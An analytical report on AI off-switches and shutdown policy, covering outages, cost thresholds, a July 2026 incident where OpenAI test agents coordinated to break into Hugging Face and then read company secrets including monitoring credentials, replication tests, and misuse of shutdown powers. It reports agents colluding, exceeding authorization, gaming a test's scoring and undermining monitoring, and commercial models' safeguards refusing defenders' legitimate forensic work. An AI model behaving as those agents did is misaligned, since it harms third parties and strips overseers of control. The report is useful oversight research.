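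On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. OpenAI fixed a routing error in about half an hour but later had further problems, while a failure at a computing centre in Memphis disrupted some Grok services for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Users in more than 70 countries reported problems, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. The programming tool Cursor then failed because of the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but customers who had planned to switch from one of these services to another would have found both in trouble.

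On 11 November, ChatGPT had problems with logins and several other features for about ten hours, according to a monitoring site cited in IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*. There seems to be no reliable estimate of what either outage cost.

These failures stopped the same kind of service that a shutdown order would, but for hours instead of weeks, and many customers could wait. The usual repairs might also be impossible under an order. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes how engineers moved work to healthy machines when the company's models produced too many errors in March 2026. That would not help if the government had ordered the model to stop everywhere.

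AI outages are becoming more common, which gives companies a reason to prepare for them even if they never expect a shutdown order. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services had 51 "major disruption days" in the first quarter of 2026, up from six in the first quarter of 2025. A major disruption day is one on which a service receives more than ten times its normal number of user complaints. Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51.

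### How to lose AI safely

Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system loses its functions in stages instead of failing all at once. For AI, the simplest method is to return to an earlier version of the model, as H.R. 9917's backup provisions suggest. This works only if the earlier version doesn't share the fault and the operator has kept enough computing power ready to run it. If the backup can handle only 30% of normal demand, someone has to decide in advance which customers get access.

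Where no model is safe, people have to take over. Jackson gives the example of someone who lets an agent manage their money but keeps a separate account it can't touch, so they can still pay their bills if the agent goes wrong. The equivalent for a hospital or power company is to keep manual controls, paper forms and enough trained staff. This costs money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong.

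Slowing a system down can be a useful step before stopping it. Jackson describes an agent that mistakenly orders a part thousands of times. With a limit of 20 orders an hour, the agent could place at most 200 if nobody noticed for ten hours. Limits also help with recovery. During its outage, AWS held back less urgent work so that the remaining capacity could serve customers waiting for an immediate answer.

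Companies also need to rehearse, because fallbacks can fail too. AWS's customer support centre moved to another region as planned, but locked out legitimate users. Its designers had planned for the account-checking system to stop responding, but not for it to return wrong results. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors. A hospital could switch off its AI for an hour on a quiet day, fix whatever went wrong, and later try a full shift.

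The people who might have to cut the power need practice too. Jackson points out that firefighters may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but it would be much harder to cut power to a data centre because an AI agent inside it was disrupting the local grid. The operator might not be able to tell which tenant's AI was responsible. Without preparation, he warns, officials might not work out what to shut down in time.

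Companies may spend too little on resilience. A company that protects itself can still suffer when a careless supplier fails, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. Researchers found the same problem with protection against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jackson suggests that companies could solve it by working together, or governments could take the lead.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

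Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody shuts the system down, including any doubt about whether the alarm is real. Let *s* be the share of the harm that a shutdown would avert, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worth ordering if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

The lowest probability that justifies it is therefore *C* ÷ (*s* × *H*).

The first example is a narrow shutdown, with invented but plausible figures. One model may be about to help criminals do $20 billion of damage, and stopping it for ten days would avert 80% of that. If its customers lose $50 million a day, the shutdown costs $500 million and is worth ordering if *p*, the probability that the threat is real, is above 3.1%. If customers can avoid 80% of their losses by switching to an earlier version of the model, the threshold falls to 0.6%.

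Now suppose a rogue AI threatens to do $20 trillion of damage, and governments could prevent half of it by shutting down all large AI data centres for 30 days. The world produces roughly $10 trillion of goods and services in that time. The table shows how the threshold rises as the economy depends more on AI.

| Share of world output lost during the shutdown | Cost | Lowest *p* that justifies it | Lowest *p* if fallbacks prevent three-quarters of the loss |
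|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 trillion | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | $0.5 trillion | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20% | $2 trillion | 20% | 5% |

If dependence grew from 2% to 20%, officials would need to be ten times as sure before acting. They might wait for better evidence, which would give the AI more time to do damage. With good fallbacks, they could act when they were 5% sure, even in the most dependent economy.

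The real cost of a shutdown would probably rise faster the longer it lasted. Many services can put off work for a day, but after a few weeks staff are exhausted, stocks run low and some businesses close for good. *C* should also include deaths, for instance from delayed medical treatment.

Officials can make the wrong choice under this rule if they compare a global shutdown only with doing nothing. Suppose a narrow shutdown would avert 40% of the $20 trillion at little cost, while a global one would avert 50% and cost $1 trillion. Compared with doing nothing, the global shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is above 10%. But it would avert only $2 trillion more than the narrow one, so it is the better choice only if *p* is above 50%.

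The rule also works poorly when the harm is extinction. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the harm comes to $8,000 trillion, and a $1 trillion shutdown with a 50% chance of working is justified once *p* reaches 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. If officials received one such alarm a month and shut AI down for 30 days each time, they would in effect impose a permanent halt. Anyone who accepts these numbers should want either a planned halt or much better ways of ruling out false alarms.

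### Why advocates still want a switch

Supporters of an off-switch reply that resilience limits the damage an AI does but leaves the AI running. This matters most if the AI keeps improving. Suppose better defences cut the damage from AI attacks by 80%, but the attacks become twice as damaging every six months. After about 14 months, the damage would be back to its original level. Defenders would be improving too, perhaps with the help of AI, so the damage might not grow this fast. But they would have to keep up indefinitely, whereas a successful shutdown would end the growth.

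A hospital's paper records would be no help against the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear, which could leave nobody to recover. Jackson deliberately sets such extreme cases aside to concentrate on accidents that society could survive. His argument is convincing for those accidents, but it doesn't rule out the need for an off-switch in the extreme cases. Resilience may also do little if a sudden advance in AI upsets the balance of power, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear it could. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces addresses this, but it would have to work against weapons nobody has seen yet.

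The two approaches also support each other. Participants in the RAND crisis exercises that Smith and colleagues ran wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis began. A homeland security secretary who knows that hospitals and banks can work for a week without AI can order a shutdown on weaker evidence, and companies will have less reason to resist. Without fallbacks, officials may not use even a switch that works perfectly, because the harm a shutdown is certain to cause may look worse to them than a catastrophe that might not happen.

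## Whether a shutdown could work in time

Officials who accept the disruption of a shutdown can still order it too late. Somebody has to detect that an AI system is doing something dangerous, trace the activity to a particular system and operator, decide to stop it, carry out that decision, and verify that no copy is still running.

Each step of a shutdown can be delayed for a different reason. Detection is quick only if somebody monitors the system and understands the alerts. Attribution depends on records that often belong to several companies. The decision takes longer when nobody knows who has the authority to make it, or when a mistake would be expensive. Execution may take minutes if one cooperative operator controls every machine, but far longer if the machines have many owners. Verification requires a complete list of the system's copies, which the operator may not have.

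### How long each step took in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is probably the best-documented case so far. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

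The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives times for the main events, in UTC:

| Step | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decide, and begin to execute | Alert at OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs, 19 July, 17:37 | 5½ hours |
| Attribute the break-in | Alert at OpenAI | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | Roughly a day |
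| Verify | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | OpenAI shuts down a leftover version from the same model family, 29 July | About 10 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack long before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. METR says many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. OpenAI does not seem to have used its off-switch, because it did not yet know anything was wrong.

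On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in and said the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared records.

The eight days in the table understate how long OpenAI had to act. One of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages in late May, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests on 27 June, but on-call staff decided there was no need to stop the tests. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not understand why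 the messages between agents mattered.

OpenAI took 22 days from the June alert to stop the tests. Its tools had detected part of the problem, but nobody connected the signs.

Verifying the shutdown took even longer than detecting the break-in. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another little-used version six days later. The delay mattered less here because the company's timeline lists no further attacks after 19 July, but a system trying to survive could do a lot in ten days.

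METR's account supports OpenAI's dates for the attack, but METR did not examine OpenAI's response. The times from 19 July onwards therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, which CrowdStrike helped to check.

### What a faster switch would have changed

About 205 hours passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face and the first stopped test run. If OpenAI had been able to stop everything the moment the alert arrived on 19 July, it would have shortened that time by 5½ hours, or less than 3%. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier.

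Those hours did matter to OpenAI itself. At 14:43, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July, the tests should have stopped about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

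Better monitoring would have helped Hugging Face much more. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A pause within half an hour of that alert could have prevented the whole attack. This is the company's estimate, made with hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes. The decision on 27 June also shows that staff can receive an alert and still let the tests continue.

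OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That seems worthwhile for internal tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. An automatic shutdown would be much riskier for a model that hospitals were using.

A government could not have moved faster than the companies, because before 20 July it would not have known whom to order to stop. The reporting deadlines in Congress's bills are also too long for an attack that lasts three days. Lieu's bill would give a company 15 days to report. His co-sponsor Moran has proposed a separate AI Incident Reporting Act, which would allow seven days and give the Commerce Department another 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Counting from 20 July, the seven-day deadline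 would have fallen on 27 July. Such reports could help prevent later incidents but would rarely help stop one in progress.

A broad shutdown might even have slowed the investigation. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A general order to stop AI would need to exempt defenders, or they would lose their fastest tools during an attack.

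### Why the right response depends on the attacker

Smith and colleagues ran their crisis exercise, "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the US president's senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials and staff filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

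The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

During the first turn, the players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would want to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its cooperation at the same time.

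The July incident raised a similar problem on a smaller scale. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For at least four days after Hugging Face's announcement, nobody could have publicly ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. A government that guessed it was and retaliated against China would have punished the wrong country.

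The players suggested some measures that make sense whoever is responsible: isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of essential services and preparing to disable dangerous robots. OpenAI did something similar on 19 July, when it began stopping its tests before it knew about the link to Hugging Face. An operator can often contain its own system on suspicion alone, whereas a government needs much better evidence before it acts against another country.

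The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. In every session they wanted to turn off vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Such a shutdown would need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, since an attacker might already control a machine's software.

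The exercise is useful evidence about what officials would want to know, but it can't show how long attribution would take, because the organisers chose the one-week gap. That gap happens to be close to the nine days OpenAI took to discover its role in the Hugging Face attack after the attack began.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers. A shutdown is much harder to carry out when the operator is unknown or unwilling, or when there are thousands of operators.

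**Published weights** are the clearest case, because nobody can recall them. An off-switch can therefore keep a dangerous ability under control only until open-weight models catch up. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different methods, it had put the gap at about one year. On the shorter estimate, if a developer locked away a dangerous model in January, the public might be able to download an equally capable one by April.

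The three-month figure relies on benchmark scores, and some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so the gap in practical work may be larger. But OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify open models with little oversight, which also makes detection harder.

**Stolen copies** pose a similar problem, except that the developer may not know they exist. A thief has no reason to report losing control of a copy, and might not notice.

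**Rented servers in many countries** are easier to stop because each has an owner who can switch it off, but it is hard to get every owner to do so. Suppose copies of a rogue AI are running in 20 countries, and each country independently has a 90% chance of shutting down its copies within a day. The chance that all 20 succeed is about 12%. To raise that to 90%, each country would need to be about 99.5% reliable. If 10 of 200 copies survived and their number doubled every day, there would be 200 again in just over four days.

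That example assumes the AI can copy itself and keep finding new servers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025), which has 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights out of a secure system. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half of the tasks in 15 groups when it had ten attempts at each. On the hardest versions, it did so in nine groups. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. It also warned that models were improving quickly.

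RepliBench measured separate skills in simplified settings, so a high score does not mean that a model could complete the whole process against real defenders. The scores may also understate a model's ability if the testers did not find the best way to use it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also much less capable than the models of late 2026. The July agents broke into other companies' systems and ran programs there, which RepliBench could only simulate. Still, OpenAI's timeline lists no case in which the agents copied their own weights to an outside machine.

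**Data centres in orbit** would put some hardware beyond the reach of inspectors and engineers. Most are still only planned. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google has said it aims to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so that country could order the operator to switch it off. A cooperative operator could do this by radio. But if the operator refused or lost control, nobody could physically unplug the satellite, and its solar panels would keep supplying power. Jamming its communications would isolate it without stopping its computers. Renewable chip licences look especially useful for satellites, because the computers on a satellite that lost contact with the licensing authority would eventually stop by themselves.

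In his account of how governments could lose the ability to halt AI, Barnett warns that the spread of chips and better training methods could make all of these problems worse.

### Whether the machine would allow it

Execution also depends on how the AI system behaves when somebody tries to stop it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In its model, the machine's only goal is to do what is best for a person. The machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to that person. *U* is negative if the action would do harm, and the machine does not know *U* for certain. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to let it act or switch it off.

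Acting immediately is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*]. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the result is whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. For any value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

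E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So a machine with this goal never does worse by letting a rational person decide, as long as waiting does no harm. If the action could be either good or bad, it does better by letting the person decide than by not doing so.

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 40 and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4. If the machine waits, the person, who knows whether the action is bad, blocks it when it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 40 = 24. The off-switch is therefore worth 20 to the machine.

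This advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and shrinks further if the person makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person chooses wrongly, by either blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. In the example, waiting is then worth 24(1 − *e*) − 20*e*, or 24 − 44*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below about 45%. The table repeats this calculation for a more confident machine.

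| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 24 | 45% of the time |
| 95% | 35.5 | 38 | 6% |
| 99% | 39.1 | 39.6 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | Never better |

A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a rational person to decide whether to switch it off, and it loses by waiting for someone who sometimes errs. But the machine might be wrong, and it would then have no reason to respect the off-switch when people most needed to use it.

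Slow decisions also weaken the machine's reason to wait. If waiting reduces the result by 1, the machine that is 99% confident does better by acting, because a perfect human decision would improve the result by only 0.5. Taking five hours to respond to an alert therefore has this effect and gives the machine more time to do damage.

The assumption about the machine's goal is the hardest to satisfy. The July agents were trying to pass a test, not to serve the interests of the people running it. OpenAI quotes written reasoning in which agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then continued. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a system to wait for permission. It describes a machine designers could aim for, one that treats human objections as evidence about what it should do, but it doesn't show that current training methods produce one.

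### How timed drills could settle the question

Estimates of how quickly anyone could stop a dangerous AI system mostly come from invented scenarios or a few incidents. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular training exercises. These exercises would provide much better evidence if outsiders timed them and checked the results.

An independent team could start a harmless test agent inside a company's network without warning the people responsible for stopping it. The agent would imitate the early signs of an escape, and the testers would record when staff noticed it, traced it to its source, decided what to do and stopped it. The testers would also hide several harmless copies on the company's other machines and count how many the staff found. This would check whether staff might repeat OpenAI's mistake of missing a version of its research model until 29 July.

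Some drills should take place at weekends, because the alert that staff dismissed on 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face both fell on Saturdays, and the alert of 19 July came on a Sunday. Other drills should involve two companies, one as the victim and the other as the unknowing source, because neither company alone had all the records needed for attribution in July.

A few successful drills would prove little. If a company passed 20 in a row, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure, so companies would probably have to automate most of them. The published results should include false alarms, since a company could stop every test agent quickly by shutting down its systems at the slightest suspicion.

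Drills could test OpenAI's 30-minute rule within weeks. If companies regularly found and stopped every test copy within an hour, a shutdown order to a cooperative developer would be a credible emergency measure. If they took days, faster switches would not be worth building until monitoring improved. However, drills can't reproduce a highly capable AI that is trying to avoid shutdown, and they provide little evidence about copies outside the company's control.

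## Who could misuse an off-switch, and which safeguards help

A switch that can stop a dangerous AI system within minutes can stop a harmless one just as quickly. An off-switch can fail in four ways:

- Officials use it on a false alarm.
- An intruder, such as a hacker, a hostile state or an AI system, takes control of it.
- Somebody with a legal right to use it does so for political or commercial gain.
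- Nobody uses it when the danger is real.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that American lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Those questions are hard because most precautions against wrongful use also hinder a shutdown in a real emergency. Waiting for a second source of evidence reduces mistaken shutdowns but takes time. Codes keep intruders out, but staff can lose them. Requiring several people to agree restrains a vindictive minister, but one of those people may be unreachable or unconvinced. If a shutdown needs six such steps and each goes smoothly 95% of the time, all six will do so only 74% of the time.

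*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut the power to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to find the hardware. Backup power on site could then keep it running after they disconnected it from the grid, as happened when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the company refused to help, the government would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

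### Lessons from nuclear command

The people who guard nuclear weapons have faced this trade-off since the 1950s. Specialists call it the "always/never" problem because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer from using a weapon can also stop an officer who is following the president's orders.

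In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe, where a few guards might be all that kept an ally's soldiers or a thief away from them. The crew receives the code only with the order to use the weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

The US armed forces worried that code locks on nuclear weapons could block or delay a launch in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Strategic Air Command had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that a missing code could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles for decades, partly because a submarine might be unable to receive the code. If Blair was right, people who feared delay more than misuse disabled a safeguard without telling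 the politicians who had ordered it. Anyone who inspects an AI off-switch should therefore check that staff actually use its safeguards.

Sastry and colleagues compared their idea of requiring several parties to approve a risky training run to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Propose AI Apocalypse Kill Switches*. The comparison works well for training, because in both cases a missing approval prevents something dangerous from starting. But if an off-switch needs several approvals and one is missing, the dangerous system keeps running.

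The locks also don't protect against a leader's mistakes or malice. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so a false alarm that convinced the president could still start a war.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

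Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But the incident shows the value of a second sensor that works in a different way, and of a person who is free to doubt the first. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log, which could discourage other officers from questioning an alarm. Petrov was also able to judge the warning partly because he had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. Officials judging an alarm about a rogue AI would have much less to compare it with, because nobody has seen an AI try to take over the world.

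The nuclear lessons need adjusting because a developer can usually restart an AI service, while nobody can undo a nuclear strike. Officials should therefore accept more false alarms for a brief pause of one model than a nuclear commander could accept for a strike.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose that a real loss of control happens once every ten years, and that a monitoring system catches 99% of these events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days.

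Ten years have about 3,650 days, so the system would produce about 3.65 false alarms. It would also produce 0.99 real ones on average. The share of alarms that are right is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.65) = 21%.

Nearly four out of five alarms would be false, even though the system sounds extremely accurate, because there are so many ordinary days on which it can raise a false alarm. Catching every real event would barely change this, but cutting false alarms to 0.01% of days would raise the share of alarms that are real to 73%.

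Officials could instead wait for a second system to confirm the first. If both were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, 99.6% of confirmed alarms would be right, but the pair would miss 2% of real events instead of 1%. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms also set off the second, perhaps because both used the same faulty records, only about 73% of confirmed alarms would be right.

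By the thresholds in the earlier examples, a single alarm with a 21% chance of being right would justify stopping one model but not a global shutdown. Stopping one model was worthwhile above about 3%, and a global shutdown was better than stopping one model only above 50%.

### Whether a mandated switch is a target

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece published in the Washington Examiner on 29 July 2026, argues that the AI Kill Switch Act would make the country less safe. Its authors, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, imagine an AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a mandated switch would not fix this and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience.

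CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* describes a mandated switch as a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and then have to defend. As banks, power grids and water companies come to rely on AI agents, an attacker who found a flaw in the switch could disrupt them. The piece concedes that its comparison with the Clipper Chip has limits, because the chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch would take a service offline. It goes too far in saying that the Chip Security Act also mandates a kill switch.

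Supporters can reply that operators can already stop their own services, because they need the same controls for everyday maintenance. Anthropic took two models offline in June without any kill-switch law. Salesforce's software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account, Axios reports. An attacker who hijacked the right administrator's login could presumably use it too. If the bill were rejected, these controls would still exist for attackers to target.

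This reply is mostly convincing for Lieu's bill, which would leave the controls with the companies. A hacker who broke into CISA could not stop a model directly. They might send a forged order, but the company could check it by phone. The bill would add more risk if CISA's rules pushed every company towards the same design, because attackers might then be able to exploit one flaw against all of them.

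A government that held its own remote off-switch, or the keys to every company's chips, would create a new target for attackers, and one break-in could affect many companies at once. Governments should therefore order operators to shut systems down rather than hold the technical controls themselves, at least where operators are willing to obey.

Existing controls need better protection too. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about and has since partly fixed. OpenAI's July agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An AI system that could switch off the monitoring would not need to attack the off-switch, because nobody would know to use it.

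### What governments do with an internet off-switch

No government has held a general power to shut down AI for long enough to show how it would use that power. But many governments have for years been able to cut off the internet, and their record is worrying.

The digital-rights group Access Now and its partners documented at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, report that Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19. They also record what was happening at the time:

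| Circumstances in 2025 | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School or university exams | 11 | 6 |

The categories overlap, since six of the election shutdowns also involved protests, and the remaining shutdowns had other triggers.

Authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns during protests. When they did, they cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns accompanied protests against the government or by opposition parties. Rosson and Anthonio found that 70 shutdowns coincided with grave abuses such as murder, torture or apparent war crimes.

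The exam shutdowns show how an extreme measure can become routine. Iraq cut off the internet nationwide 36 times between May and September to stop students from cheating. Syria kept up the practice after the fall of the Assad regime, which had started it. Rosson and Anthonio count each exam period as one shutdown, so the 11 in the table include all 36 of Iraq's interruptions.

Many internet shutdowns last much longer than those imposed for exams. Tanzania's government cut off the whole country for five days while it violently suppressed protests over an election. Togo's government slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September, and blocked some platforms for up to three months. Across 33 countries, 75 shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026. As people turned to satellite internet, governments and other perpetrators cut off those services too, 14 times in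 2025, up from four in 2024.

Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns, counts blocks on individual platforms as well as blackouts. The Internet Society's online tracker, *Internet Shutdowns*, gives a much lower total of 96 shutdowns in 14 countries between January 2025 and January 2026. It estimates that they lasted 23,450 hours in all, or about ten days each on average. Both counts show governments using the power repeatedly, and UNESCO has warned that they increasingly do so during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026).

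Nearly three-quarters of the world's countries had no documented internet shutdown in 2025, so this record doesn't show that every government with an AI off-switch would abuse it. Governments also cut off the internet mainly because people use it to organise and share evidence of abuses, and AI services are less important for that so far. But more people now get their news and advice from chatbots, and a government that disliked a chatbot's answers before an election might find a reason to call it dangerous. Unlike blocking a website at home, an order to the developer could also shut the chatbot down in other countries.

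The United States had its own argument over an "internet kill switch" in 2010. Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and order the companies that run critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics feared that a president could use this power to shut down the internet. The sponsors replied that their bill had time limits and was narrower than a power the president already had. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take over communications facilities when there is a war or a threat of one.

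In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off internet access for nearly the whole country during protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The next month, the senators reintroduced their bill with a clause denying anyone in government the authority to shut down the internet. Opponents still blocked the bill, which would have created a new power with some limits, and the older, vaguer Section 706 stayed in force.

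The same could happen with AI. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Outsiders could not check the Commerce Department's reasons for its June directive to Anthropic because the department did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time.

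Secrecy is especially damaging when a government has already quarrelled with the company. Also in 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law that officials had previously used against foreign suppliers such as Huawei. A federal judge found the attempt was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*. No public evidence shows that the June directive had a similar motive, but when an order is unpublished, the public cannot tell whether it is a sincere safety measure or revenge.

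Companies could also gain from shutdown powers. If a developer's model were suspended in the weeks after its launch, customers might switch to rivals, so rivals would have a reason to exaggerate any weakness they found in the model.

### How many people should have to agree

Suppose five people hold keys to an off-switch. If somebody proposes a wrongful shutdown, each keyholder has a 2% chance of consenting by mistake. If the shutdown is justified, each has only a 90% chance of consenting, because some may have doubts or be unreachable. Assume for now that they decide independently.

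| Keys needed | Chance that a wrongful shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Two of five | 0.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 92% |
| All five | Almost 0% | 59% |

If five people each hold a key, each might independently have a 2% chance of approving a wrongful shutdown and a 90% chance of approving a justified one. When any one key is enough, a wrongful shutdown goes ahead unless all five people refuse, so its probability is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. When all five keys are necessary, one refusal blocks a justified shutdown, so the probability that it goes ahead is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Requiring three keys makes a wrongful shutdown over 1,000 times less likely than requiring one, and blocks fewer than one in 100 justified shutdowns.

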